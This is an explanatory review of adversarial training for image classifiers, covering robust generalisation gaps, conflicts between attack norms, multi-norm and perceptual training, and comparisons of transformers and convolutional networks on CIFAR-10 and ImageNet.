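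η is the learning rate, κ the momentum and gᵢ the variance of the gradient noise. The cloud is narrower in steeper directions, which largely cancels the effect of the curvature. Doubling gᵢ doubles this expression, whereas raising the curvature from 5% to 20% of the stable limit increases it by only 19%. Curvature has a much larger effect near the limit.

The second drop is harder to explain, because the variance term fell sharply again at epoch 150 but robust test accuracy declined further in the final stage. The estimates cover at most 20 directions in a network with about 11 million weights, so they can't establish which term dominates the full bound. They also rely on Hessian eigenvalues, which Stutz and colleagues found depend on the scale of the weights and don't correlate with robustness across networks. This is less of a problem within a single run, but the scale of the weights can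 also change during training.

AWP kept the curvature and gradient noise low in Xu and Zhang's experiments. But its training loss stayed high and its bias terms drifted away from zero, so they suspect that it penalises curvature too heavily. They also prove that a network can't reach a sufficiently low adversarial training loss without high curvature in some directions. This suggests that making the loss flat in every direction would prevent the network from learning to withstand attacks.

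### Correlation and intervention

A cause of the gap should predict it across many kinds of networks, not just within one training run. According to Xu and Zhang, *Fantastic Robustness Measures* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) concludes that no single measure reliably indicates robust generalisation. This suggests that sharpness doesn't fully explain the gap, though it may still contribute in some settings.

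Research on ordinary training has reached a similar conclusion. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested 24 measures on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and found that some predicted generalisation in most settings but none did in all, a failure that averaging over settings had hidden. *Position* (2025) adds that modest changes to training usually have little effect on generalisation, so a measure that changes a lot when they are made probably doesn't capture the cause of generalisation.

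Interventions provide better evidence, and sharpness has the most direct support. AWP is designed to change sharpness, and it narrows the gap. Stutz and colleagues found that Entropy-SGD, an optimiser designed to find flat minima in ordinary training, improves robustness. Weight averaging seems to help as well. But these methods also change how closely the network fits its training images, which itself affects the gap.

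A fairer test would compare networks with the same robust training accuracy, such as Luo and colleagues' AWP and HICAT networks on CIFAR-10. If sharpness explains the gap, the HICAT network, which had the smaller gap, should also be flatter, even though only AWP was designed for flatness.

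## Why does robustness to one attack fail against another?

A network can lose as much robustness when the type of attack changes as when the images change. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 against l-infinity attacks. It had 71.0% robust accuracy on test images under l-infinity attacks but only 16.4% under l1 attacks, an unseen-attack gap of 54.6 points.

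### What each norm allows

An l-infinity budget and an l2 budget can each allow changes that the other forbids. With an l-infinity budget of 8/255, an attacker can move all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.031 at once. This change has an l2 length of 8/255 × √3,072 = 1.74, so an l2 budget of 1.5 forbids it. But that l2 budget lets the attacker move a single value across the full range from 0 to 1, about 32 times as far as the l-infinity budget permits.

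The overlap is smaller at the usual l2 budget of 128/255. An attacker who respects both limits can change at most 256 of the 3,072 values by the full 8/255, because 8/255 × √256 = 128/255. Training against l-infinity attacks mostly uses faint changes spread over the whole image, while an l2 or l1 attacker can concentrate the change in a few places.

For a linear classifier, an l-infinity attack removes ε times the l1 norm of the weights from the margin, as before. An l1 attack removes ε times the largest absolute weight, because the attacker does best to put the whole perturbation on the input value with that weight (ignoring the limits of the pixel range). We can compare two sets of weights that both have an l2 norm of 1, using an l-infinity budget of 8/255 and an l1 budget of 2000/255, or 7.84.

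| Weights | Margin lost to l-infinity attack | Margin lost to l1 attack |
|---|---|---|
| One weight of 1, the rest zero | 0.03 | 7.84 |
| 3,072 equal weights | 1.74 | 0.14 |

Relying on a single value protects the classifier against l-infinity attacks and exposes it to l1 attacks. Spreading the weight evenly does the reverse.

### When two kinds of robustness exclude each other

Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier, linear or non-linear, can avoid this conflict in one simple problem they took from Tsipras and colleagues. Each example has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature and d weak ones. The strong feature equals the label with a fixed high probability and otherwise has the opposite sign. Each weak feature is the label times a small number η, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

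Suppose the strong feature is right 95% of the time, d is 10,000 and η is 0.02. An l-infinity attacker has a budget of 2η = 0.04, and an l1 attacker has a budget of 2. Two simple classifiers then have these accuracies:

| Classifier uses | No attack | l-infinity attack | l1 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Sum of weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% |

The l-infinity attacker can't change the sign of the strong feature, but it can shift each weak feature's average from 0.02 to −0.02. The l1 attacker can flip the strong feature, but it can reduce the sum of the weak features, which averages 200, by only 2.

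Combining the features doesn't help. The l-infinity attack leaves a positive example with its own strong feature but the weak features of a negative one. The l1 attack produces the same mixture by flipping the strong feature of a negative example. A classifier can't tell the two apart, so its accuracies under the two attacks can't total more than 100%. Its average error is therefore at least 50%, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

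Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar result for l-infinity attacks and small rotations or shifts of the image. The rotations and shifts move the strong feature to a position where the classifier can't distinguish it from the weak ones. They acknowledge that distributions like these are much simpler than real data, so results about them don't necessarily mean that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice.

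### How strong the conflict is on real images

Tramèr and Boneh also trained networks against both norms to measure the conflict on CIFAR-10. One method trains on both attacked versions of each image and averages their losses. The other trains only on the version with the higher loss. The last column gives worst-case accuracy under the two attacks.

| Trained against | Clean | l-infinity, 4/255 | l1, 2000/255 | Both |
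|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| l-infinity | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| l1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Both, average loss | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Both, higher loss | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

The two kinds of robustness conflict, but much less than in the simplified problem. The best joint network's two robust accuracies total 128.2%, well above that problem's theoretical limit of 100%. Its worst-case accuracy is 61.1%, compared with 66.2% for a hypothetical network that matched both specialists, and its clean accuracy is about the same as theirs. Robustness to l1 attacks also carries over to l-infinity attacks much better than the reverse. The l1 network's unseen-attack gap is 12.8 points, less than a quarter of the l-infinity network's.

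Joint training left a large robust generalisation gap. Both jointly trained networks reached 100% accuracy on the training images, and Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks memorise more because they can't find features that resist both attacks. If the 100% refers to attacked images, as their discussion implies, the better network has a gap of about 39 percentage points. Narrowing the unseen-attack gap may therefore widen the gap between accuracy on training and test images.

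A network that withstands two attacks separately can still fail when an attacker combines them. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network against both l-infinity noise and small rotations and shifts. Its worst-case accuracy was 65.7% when the attacker had to choose one type for each image, but 56.0% when the attacker could split the perturbation budget between them. Mixing l-infinity and l1 changes lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. This fits their theorem that such mixtures do not strengthen an attack on a linear classifier.

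Measuring the unseen-attack gap also requires a strong attack in the new norm. The MNIST network that Tramèr and Boneh trained against l-infinity attacks had 91.1% accuracy under the training attack and seemed almost as robust to l2 attacks, with 78.1% accuracy under l2 PGD. The strongest combination of l2 attacks, including one that uses no gradients, reduced accuracy to 11.3%, which increased the measured gap from 13.0 to 79.8 percentage points.

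On MNIST, a network trained against l-infinity attacks can fail against l2 attacks because its first layer learned filters that ignore pixels below 0.3, the training budget. This thresholding makes l-infinity attacks easy to defend against, but an l2 attacker can push a few black pixels past the threshold. The filters' gradient is zero until a pixel crosses the threshold, so PGD can't use it to choose which pixels to push. Training against l-infinity, l2 and l1 attacks together didn't solve the problem, and the best network's worst-case accuracy was 52.4%.

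A network can even overfit to one method of searching for adversarial examples within a single norm. The standard l1 version of PGD changes only one pixel value per step, so Tramèr and Boneh wrote a faster attack that changes all values with large gradients at once. Training with a fixed share of values changed per step didn't make the network robust to l1 attacks in general, so they had to vary the share at random between 0.5% and 20%.

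### Transfer between budgets

Changing the attack's budget is a milder test than changing its norm, because every perturbation allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained a separate ResNet-18 at each of several l-infinity budgets and tested every network at all of them. The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results, all under 20-step PGD except those in the last column.

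| Training budget | Clean | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 8/255, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.09% | 57.86% | 0.14% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 93.09% | 86.80% | 51.01% | 20.50% | 7.12% |
| 4/255 | 88.51% | 83.92% | 65.51% | 36.57% | 26.78% |
| 8/255 | 84.07% | 80.27% | 65.71% | 43.10% | 31.29% |
| All, with the budget as an input | 93.85% | 87.46% | 66.36% | 45.16% | 25.28% |

Any network loses accuracy as the attack grows, so each network should be compared with one trained at the test budget. Hou and Liu conclude that robustness learned at one budget generalises poorly to others. Their figures support this mainly when the test budget is larger than the training budget. Under 8/255 attacks, the network trained at 1/255 is 22.6 points less accurate than the one trained at 8/255. But under 4/255 attacks, the network trained at 8/255 matches the one trained at 4/255, with both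 PGD and AutoAttack. It is less accurate on clean images and under very small attacks, where it trails the network trained at 1/255 by 6.5 points.

The last row shows Hou and Liu's remedy, a single network that takes the budget as an extra input and uses it to rescale and shift its internal features. This adds only 4.6% to the parameter count. Each training example gets a randomly drawn budget. In the PGD columns, the network beats the specialist at every non-zero budget.

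Hou and Liu write that the method also matches or beats the specialists under AutoAttack, but their results contradict this. At 8/255 it scores 25.28%, compared with 31.29% for the specialist, and with a Wide ResNet the deficit grows to 13 points. The specialist is also a weak baseline, since other studies report about 42% under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 at the end of plain PGD training. The method also needs the attacker's budget as an input. When Hou and Liu fixed this input at 8/255, robust accuracy at that budget stayed the same, but clean accuracy fell from 93.85% to 87.44%.

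### Tests with many unseen attacks

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019) argue in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* that defenders are unlikely to have every future attack available during training, and that realistic attacks won't be limited to changes that are small when measured by a norm. Their benchmark for ImageNet classifiers, ImageNet-UA, contains 18 new attacks.

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed comparison of defences. It tests 16 CIFAR-10 networks against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. The attacks include those bounded by the three norms, colour shifts, JPEG-based changes and two kinds of spatial distortion. For each of the 180 attacks, a network's score is its accuracy divided by that of a ResNet-18 trained against that attack, times 100. A network with 30% accuracy scores 50 if the ResNet-18 has 60%.

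The best average score was 67.76, but the best worst-case score (a network's lowest score on any single attack) was only 3.30. Since no specialist can exceed 100% accuracy, even the network with that score had at most 3.3% accuracy under some attack, less than the 10% expected from guessing. Worst-case accuracy across all 180 attacks can't be any higher.

Spatial distortions were the hardest to withstand. No network scored above 38.48 on elastic attacks, which warp the image, or above 50.35 on StAdv, which shifts pixels slightly. These results are consistent with the fact that moving an edge by one pixel can change many pixel values by a large amount while leaving the picture looking almost the same.

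Dai and colleagues also tracked networks during training and found that longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score. The decline came from elastic attacks alone. Adding a million synthetic training images also raised the average score, to 69.14, but had little effect on the worst-case score.

A larger study suggests that these limits aren't peculiar to a few defences. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) evaluated 706 robust models under 23 shifts in the data and six unforeseen threat models, and found that robustness declined severely. Because robustness under the original conditions predicted robustness under the new ones, they conclude that existing methods are unlikely to reach high robustness under such shifts. This conclusion covers changes in the images as well as in the attack, so it doesn't isolate the unseen-attack gap. A 2024 version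 of the study reports that extra data, data augmentation, newer architectures and some forms of regularisation help.

### Training against several norms

The most direct remedy is to train against more attacks. Tramèr and Boneh's joint training completes a separate attack in each norm and then chooses the most harmful result, so the computation required grows with the number of norms. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2019) combines the norms within a single attack. At each step, the attack computes one move suited to each norm, projects each result back into that norm's budget, and keeps the one with the highest loss. It can therefore switch between norms while building an adversarial example.

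Training against two norms can also protect against a third. In 2022, Croce and Hein proposed taking a network already trained against one norm and fine-tuning it for a few epochs against l1 and l-infinity attacks only. The linear case shows why they could leave out l2. The square of the weights' l2 norm is never more than their l1 norm times their largest weight, so for an l1 budget ε₁ and an l-infinity budget ε∞,

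$$\sqrt{\epsilon_1\epsilon_\infty}\;\|w\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{\,\epsilon_\infty\|w\|_1 \cdot \epsilon_1\|w\|_\infty\,}$$

For a linear classifier, an l2 attack with budget √(ε₁ε∞) removes at most the geometric mean of the margins that the l-infinity and l1 attacks remove, which can't exceed the larger of the two. A linear classifier that withstands both attacks therefore withstands the l2 attack. An l-infinity budget of 8/255 and an l1 budget of 2000/255 cover l2 attacks up to 126.5/255, almost the usual 128/255. Deep networks are only roughly linear near each image, so this gives reason to expect l2 robustness from them but doesn't guarantee it.

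This argument does not cover spatial distortions, and the benefit of multi-norm training against them is less clear. The network with the highest average score on Dai and colleagues' benchmark, 67.76, was trained against all three norms with extra data. Less than 9% of the benchmark's attacks were among those it had trained on, so the score mostly reflects unseen attacks or unseen strengths. A network of the same architecture, trained only against l2 attacks with a million synthetic images, came second at 65.44. A three-norm network trained without extra data scored 63.54, and its clean accuracy was 81.45%, compared with 91.79% for the l2 network. Much of the apparent benefit of training against more norms may therefore come from the extra data.

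The more recent *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tries to reduce the conflict between norms by training one copy of the network against l-infinity attacks and another against l2 attacks. A third network keeps a running average of their weights. After an initial period, the method regularly resets both copies to this average so that they don't drift too far apart to combine. Wang and colleagues report better robustness across the two norms than earlier methods. Training includes both norms, though, so this result doesn't measure robustness to unseen attacks.

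### Training on perceptual distance

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi tried to defend against unseen attacks by measuring the size of a perturbation differently. Their method, perceptual adversarial training, uses LPIPS, a distance based on how much a neural network's internal representation of an image changes. LPIPS matches human judgements of similarity more closely than the norms do. At each training step, the attack searches for the most harmful image within a fixed LPIPS distance of the original, and the network trains on the result. The attack can therefore use changes such as a slight shift of the whole picture, which can be large in l2 but small in LPIPS.

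In Dai and colleagues' benchmark, a perceptually trained ResNet-50 had the best score on StAdv, 50.35, although StAdv wasn't part of its training. On the worst-case measure it scored only 3.04, second to a variant with an added regularisation term, which scored 3.30. Clean accuracy was 71.58% for the first network and 72.47% for the variant, about 20 points below the l2-trained network with synthetic images. Differences in architecture and data account for an unknown part of that gap. Perceptual training thus gives some protection against distortions that norm-based training misses, but it comes with much lower clean accuracy, and the network still fails almost completely against some attacks.

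The choice of starting network may also matter. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) fine-tuned 40 pretrained networks on six datasets using only l-infinity attacks with a budget of 4/255, and also tested them on l1 and l2 attacks and on common corruptions such as blur and snow. Convolutional networks generally kept more of their performance than attention-based ones. TRADES beat plain adversarial training overall, especially in large networks, and updating all the weights worked better than training only the final layer.

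## Do transformers or convolutional networks generalise better after adversarial training?

The two largest studies of this question have conflicting results. One trained 20 architectures from scratch and found that transformers generalise better, while the other fine-tuned 40 pretrained networks and found that convolutional ones do. Both compare accuracy on test images under several kinds of attack, so they provide evidence about the unseen-attack gap but little evidence about the robust generalisation gap.

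### Twenty architectures trained from scratch

In *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022) trained 20 architectures on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Six were convolutional, and most of the others used attention, alone or combined with convolution. On CIFAR-10, the researchers trained every network for 100 epochs against l-infinity PGD with a budget of 8/255, using the same optimiser, learning-rate schedule and data augmentation. They then attacked the test images under the l-infinity, l2 and l1 norms and ranked the networks by worst-case accuracy.

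The table gives eight of the CIFAR-10 results. PVTv2 and Swin are both transformers. PVTv2 processes the image at several resolutions, and Swin restricts attention to small windows. CoAtNet and CvT combine convolution and attention.

| Architecture | Type | Clean | l-infinity PGD | l-infinity AutoAttack | l2 PGD | l1 PGD | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVTv2 | Attention | 75.99% | 46.48% | 38.18% | 35.77% | 46.14% | 33.54% |
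| CoAtNet | Hybrid | 77.73% | 48.27% | 39.85% | 33.80% | 42.30% | 32.17% |
| ViT | Attention | 78.76% | 46.02% | 38.00% | 30.86% | 39.27% | 29.24% |
| VGG | Convolution | 84.30% | 50.87% | 41.66% | 26.78% | 31.48% | 25.32% |
| Swin | Attention | 80.44% | 48.61% | 41.31% | 26.58% | 30.47% | 25.04% |
| WideResNet | Convolution | 89.54% | 55.17% | 44.13% | 22.55% | 23.68% | 20.88% |
| ResNet | Convolution | 87.92% | 54.18% | 45.40% | 17.52% | 15.90% | 14.32% |
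| CvT | Hybrid | 73.76% | 41.36% | 33.67% | 12.75% | 9.25% | 8.76% |

WideResNet is 8.7 points more accurate than PVTv2 under the training attack, but its worst-case accuracy is 12.7 points lower. WideResNet's unseen-attack gap is 32.6 points for l2 attacks and 31.5 for l1, compared with 10.7 and 0.3 for PVTv2. Liu and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks overfit to l-infinity attacks. They saw a similar pattern with TRADES training.

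Network type is only a rough guide, though. CvT uses attention and had the lowest worst-case accuracy of all 20 networks, while VGG, an old and simple convolutional design, did slightly better than Swin. Even PVTv2 loses nearly all its lead over WideResNet if it cuts the image into single-pixel patches.

The networks also range in size from 0.68 million to 55.85 million parameters, so Liu and colleagues picked three pairs of similar size.

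| Convolutional network | Parameters | Worst case | Other network | Parameters | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt | 9.12M | 12.18% | ViT | 9.78M | 29.24% |
| ResNet | 23.52M | 14.32% | ViTAE | 23.18M | 28.13% |
| DenseNet | 1.12M | 19.48% | MLP-Mixer | 0.68M | 27.42% |

Size doesn't explain the difference. Attention can't explain MLP-Mixer's lead over DenseNet either, because MLP-Mixer has no attention layers. It mixes information between patches using weights that stay the same for every image.

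On the full ImageNet dataset, Liu and colleagues compared only a ViT and a ResNet. The ViT had a worst-case accuracy of 24.77% and the ResNet 20.08%. The difference was 4.7 points, compared with 14.9 on CIFAR-10, and they attribute the smaller difference to the larger training set. But ImageNet also has larger images and 100 times as many classes, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of data.

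### How the attack budgets affect the ranking

The l2 and l1 budgets in this study were unusually large.

| Test | l-infinity | l2 | l1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 1.5 | 40 |
| Common choices, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.5 | 7.84 |
| Liu and colleagues, ImageNette | 8/255 | 8 | 1,600 |
| *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, images of the same size | 4/255 | 2 | 75 |

On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues kept the usual l-infinity budget but allowed larger l2 and l1 changes. Their l2 budget was three times the common 128/255, which Rice and colleagues used, and their l1 budget was five times the common 2000/255, which Tramèr and Boneh used.

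With these budgets, the ranking depends almost entirely on the l2 and l1 attacks. For each of the eight networks in the table, the lower of its l2 and l1 accuracies is within 2.3 points of its worst-case accuracy, so the l-infinity attack defeats very few additional images. The convolutional networks do better against the l-infinity attack, which would affect the ranking more if the l2 and l1 budgets were smaller.

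A recent result suggests how much this could matter for l2. In *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using PGD with a budget of 8/255. Its accuracy under l2 AutoAttack with the common budget of 0.5 was 62.37%, higher than the l-infinity accuracy of any of the 20 architectures, so the l2 attack may be the milder one at that budget.

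The l1 attack could still greatly reduce accuracy. Tramèr and Boneh's Wide ResNet, which was trained against l-infinity attacks, had only 16.4% accuracy at an l1 budget of 7.84. The WideResNet of Liu and colleagues had 23.68% at a much larger budget of 40, which is surprisingly high. Training with twice Tramèr and Boneh's l-infinity budget probably helped. But the l1 attack may also have missed many adversarial examples, since Liu and colleagues used PGD for l1 and l2, and AutoAttack only for l-infinity. They have released their networks' weights, so others could check the ranking with stronger attacks and several budgets.

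### Forty pretrained networks

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* fine-tunes its 40 networks, all pretrained on large image collections, using every combination of two losses (plain adversarial training and TRADES) and three methods: updating all the weights for 50 epochs, updating all the weights for 5 epochs, or training only the final layer for 50 epochs. Repeating this on six small datasets, each with between 1,020 and 6,922 training images, gives 1,440 fine-tuned networks.

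The main ranking uses the Borda score, a method borrowed from elections. Each of the six datasets has five tests: clean images, l-infinity, l2 and l1 attacks, and common corruptions. This gives 30 separate rankings of the 80 combinations of network and loss by accuracy. Ignoring ties, a combination gets 79 points for coming first in a ranking, 78 for second, and so on.

With 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, the highest overall Borda score went to the base version of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network that borrows several design choices from transformers. It had been pretrained on ImageNet-22k, a larger version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, and fine-tuned with TRADES. Its score was 2,281 out of a possible 2,370, which means it came about fourth on average. A convolutional network also had the best Borda score on each of the six datasets.

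The Borda score ignores how far apart the networks' accuracies are, so the benchmark also adds up each network's 30 accuracies. Dividing by 30 gives an average of 66.0% for the winning ConvNeXt, 62.9% for the best hybrid (a CoAtNet) and 60.2% for the best pure attention network (a Swin).

Hybrids scored highest on a different measure, the mean absolute correlation. For each pair of tests, the benchmark ranks the networks of one type by their accuracy on each test and calculates how strongly the two rankings are correlated. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical or exactly reversed, and 0 means they are unrelated. The average over all pairs of tests and all datasets was 0.871 for hybrids, 0.816 for attention networks and 0.740 for convolutional networks.

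*A Guide to Robust Generalization* interprets a high correlation as more uniform robustness, but the correlation doesn't show how much accuracy a network loses when the attack changes. If three networks have accuracies of 70%, 60% and 50% on clean images and 30%, 20% and 10% under l1 attacks, the correlation is 1 because their order is the same, even though each network has lost 40 points. A high correlation is still useful, since it means that a test with one attack is a good guide to which hybrid will do best against others. However, only five or six of the 40 networks were hybrids, depending on whether EdgeNeXt counts as one.

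### Convolutional networks differ from each other too

The 40 networks differ in size and pretraining as well as type, so the overall ranking doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. The table compares networks of similar size with the same kind of pretraining. Each figure is an average over the 30 tests after full fine-tuning with TRADES for 50 epochs, calculated from the benchmark's sum scores. Large networks have 80 to 90 million parameters and medium ones 25 to 30 million.

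| Size and pretraining | ConvNeXt | ResNet-50 | Swin | ViT or DeiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, ImageNet-1k | 54.7% | | | 41.7% |
| Large, ImageNet-22k then 1k | 56.7% | | 60.2% | 25.9% |
| Large, adversarial on ImageNet-1k | 55.4% | | | 30.9% |
| Medium, ImageNet-1k | 52.0% | 29.6% | 33.3% | 30.5% |
| Medium, adversarial on ImageNet-1k | 49.0% | 32.8% | | 44.0% |

(ImageNet-1k is the usual version of ImageNet, and DeiT is a vision transformer with a training recipe designed to need less data.)

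ConvNeXt beats the plain vision transformers in every row, but Swin beats ConvNeXt in the one row where both appear at the large size. Swin also beats it under plain adversarial training, by 55.9% to 50.4%. At the medium size, ConvNeXt is 22 points ahead of ResNet-50, although both are convolutional and were trained on the same data. This gap is larger than the one between ConvNeXt and Swin, so it is more accurate to say that ConvNeXt generalises better than to say that convolutional networks do.

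Poor tuning may explain some of the vision transformers' low scores. The large ViT averaged 41.7% accuracy after pretraining on ImageNet-1k but 25.9% after pretraining on the larger dataset first, and additional training images seem unlikely to cause such a large drop.

The four adversarially pretrained ConvNeXt, ViT and DeiT networks in the table, all from Singh, Croce and Hein's *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023), make a more even comparison. ConvNeXt leads by 24.5 points at the large size but only 5 at the medium size, where the DeiT is slightly ahead on the Borda score. When *A Guide to Robust Generalization* trained only the final layer, this DeiT ranked first with one loss and second with the other. Its pretrained features were therefore the most useful when left unchanged, although ConvNeXt gained more from further training.

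### Why the two studies disagree

Neither study compared the two winners, because the first did not include ConvNeXt and the second did not include PVTv2. Their results agree more closely on the designs that both tested. CoAtNet came second of 20 in one study, and its larger versions came second and third of 80 in the other. An ordinary ResNet came 18th of 20, and a ResNet-50 with ordinary pretraining came 64th and 65th of 80.

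The scores also measure different things. Worst-case accuracy depends on a network's weakest point, whereas the Borda and sum scores give equal weight to all five tests. Two of those tests, one on clean images and one on the l-infinity attack used in training, involve no unseen perturbations. A third, accuracy on corrupted images, was closely related to clean accuracy in the benchmark.

This favours convolutional networks, which were also better on clean and corrupted CIFAR-10 images in the study by Liu and colleagues. Their WideResNet classified 81.48% of corrupted images correctly, and PVTv2 69.12%. Averaging the five kinds of accuracy, with AutoAttack for the l-infinity norm, gives 52.3% for WideResNet and 53.0% for PVTv2. With the same networks and attacks, PVTv2 therefore leads by 12.7 points in worst-case accuracy but by less than one point in average accuracy.

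Pretraining probably matters too. Convolutional networks have a built-in focus on local patterns, much of which vision transformers have to learn from data. Pretraining should reduce that disadvantage, yet the plain vision transformers did better in the study that didn't use it. So pretraining can't be the whole explanation, and its main effect may be on how well each network adapts to a few thousand new images.

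The two studies also handled tuning differently. Liu and colleagues used the same settings for every architecture in their main comparison, which is fair only if the settings suit all of them equally well. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* tuned the learning rates and weight decay separately for each network, loss and dataset, within a limit of 140 minutes of computing time. This is closer to what a practitioner would do, but the time limit allows more settings to be tested on small networks than on large ones.

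### Training recipes on ImageNet

*Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) examined the role of the training recipe, using ResNet-50 and a DeiT of similar size. After adversarial training on ImageNet, ResNet-50 had 32.26% accuracy under AutoAttack and the DeiT about 35.5%.

They first tried training each network with the other's recipe. The usual recipe for convolutional networks, with SGD and little data augmentation, made the transformer worse, which they put down to overfitting. The transformer's optimiser, AdamW, made ResNet-50's adversarial training collapse when they applied it directly, and the stronger augmentation didn't help ResNet-50 either. Changing ResNet-50's activation function, the non-linear step between layers, did help. With GELU, the smooth function common in transformers, instead of ReLU, it reached the same 35.5% as the DeiT. In this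 case at least, the transformer's advantage under the training attack did not come from attention.

Many published comparisons don't control for such differences. *EasyRobust* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a software toolkit whose standard recipe trains convolutional networks for 90 epochs with light augmentation and vision transformers for 300 epochs with heavy augmentation. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) uses four networks from other collections and notes that ResNet-101 had a shorter training schedule than the rest. The table shows ImageNet accuracy under l-infinity AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255.

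| Network | Type | EasyRobust | Reznik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Convolution | 41.04% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | Attention | 43.04% | 49.7% |
| Swin-B | Attention | 47.42% | |
| ConvNeXt-L | Convolution | | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | Attention | | 62.3% |

The ViT leads ResNet-101 by 2.0 points in one collection and 7.5 in the other, even though the architectures and threat model are the same. Most of the change comes from the ViT, whose accuracy differs by 6.7 points between the two. Reznik and colleagues report results on only 1,000 images, where chance alone can easily move an accuracy by a point or two, but not by 6.7. The training recipe seems to matter more here than the choice between these two architectures.

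ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L are the fairest comparison in the table, because both have almost 200 million parameters and trained for 300 epochs with AdamW and strong augmentation. Swin-L leads by 2.2 points, or 22 of the 1,000 images. So a modern convolutional network and a modern transformer of the same size, trained with a similar recipe, are about equally robust to the training attack. These figures don't show which would do better under an l2 or l1 attack.

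### Vision transformers trained from scratch on CIFAR-10

Vision transformers can do badly when trained from scratch on small datasets, and not only against the attack used in training. Wei and colleagues compared ViT-B/16 with DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, using several adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10. With two existing methods, DenseNet-121 had 61.0% and 62.7% accuracy under l2 AutoAttack, while the ViT had 52.4% and 48.5%. The ViT's clean accuracy was also lower. Wei and colleagues report the same weakness for every method they tried, including their own.

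This looks like the opposite of what Liu and colleagues found, since their ViT withstood l2 attacks much better than most of their convolutional networks. But Wei and colleagues used an l2 budget of 0.5, a third of that in the earlier study, and a very different transformer. Their ViT-B/16 has about 87 million parameters and uses patches 16 pixels wide, so it would divide a CIFAR-10 image into only four patches unless the image was enlarged first. Liu and colleagues' ViT had 9.78 million parameters and used patches 4 pixels wide, which gives 64 patches.

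Wei and colleagues offer two explanations for the lower accuracy of vision transformers (ViTs). The first is that ViTs underfit small datasets, and adversarial training makes this worse by placing further demands on the network. The second is that ViTs have noisier gradients, so attacks during training find worse perturbations. To test the second, they measured how much the size of the gradient varied from batch to batch, relative to its average. The result was 0.345 for the ViT, 0.268 for DenseNet-121 and 0.247 for ResNet-18. This supports the claim that ViTs have noisier gradients, but three networks are too few to show that the noise causes the lower accuracy.

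Underfitting needs a different test, because a network that underfits should have low robust accuracy on both its training images and new ones, and therefore a small robust generalisation gap.

Likewise, PVTv2's high worst-case accuracy doesn't mean that its gap is smaller than WideResNet's. Liu and colleagues tracked robust accuracy on training and test images every ten epochs, but they used it to check for robust overfitting and ranked the networks on test accuracy alone.

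## Do attention layers help because their weights are sparser?

Liu and colleagues, whose ranking of 20 architectures favoured transformers, believe that attention layers generalise well because most of their weights are close to zero. "Weights" here means the parameters a layer learns in training, not the attention weights it computes for each image. If that explanation is right, attention itself isn't essential, and a convolutional network with equally sparse weights should generalise about as well.

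### From an l1 limit to attention

The argument starts from linear classifiers, where limiting the l1 norm of the weights removes the dimension factor from the complexity bound for l-infinity attacks. Yin and colleagues found a similar dependence on dimension in neural networks. For networks with one hidden layer, they also proved a bound on a surrogate loss, which is easier to analyse than the true worst-case loss. They concluded only that limiting the l1 norm "might be a potential way" to improve robust generalisation.

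Liu and colleagues carry this reasoning over to a simplified transformer block,

$$f(x) = W\,\phi(Ax)$$

where A stands for the attention layer, φ for an activation function and W for the layer that follows. Their proof treats the block as similar to a two-layer network, so small l1 norms again give a smaller bound. They then measure the weights of trained networks, find that attention layers are sparser, and infer that attention should generalise better.

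The simplification removes what is special about attention, because it makes A an ordinary matrix that stays the same for every image. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer attention to any other layer with small weights. It also gives only an upper bound on a surrogate loss, so a smaller bound for one network doesn't prove that its gap is smaller.

### Counting the weights near zero

Liu and colleagues count a weight as zero if it is smaller than 1% of the largest weight, and define sparsity as the share of such weights. This measure differs from the l1 norm in the theorem. Multiplying every weight by ten leaves the sparsity unchanged but makes the l1 norm ten times larger.

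A single large weight can raise both the sparsity and the l1 norm. Suppose a layer has 999 weights of 0.5 and one of 1, so its sparsity is zero and its l1 norm is 500.5. If the largest weight grows to 60, the threshold rises to 0.6 and the sparsity rises to 99.9%. But the l1 norm also rises, to 559.5, which makes the bound worse.

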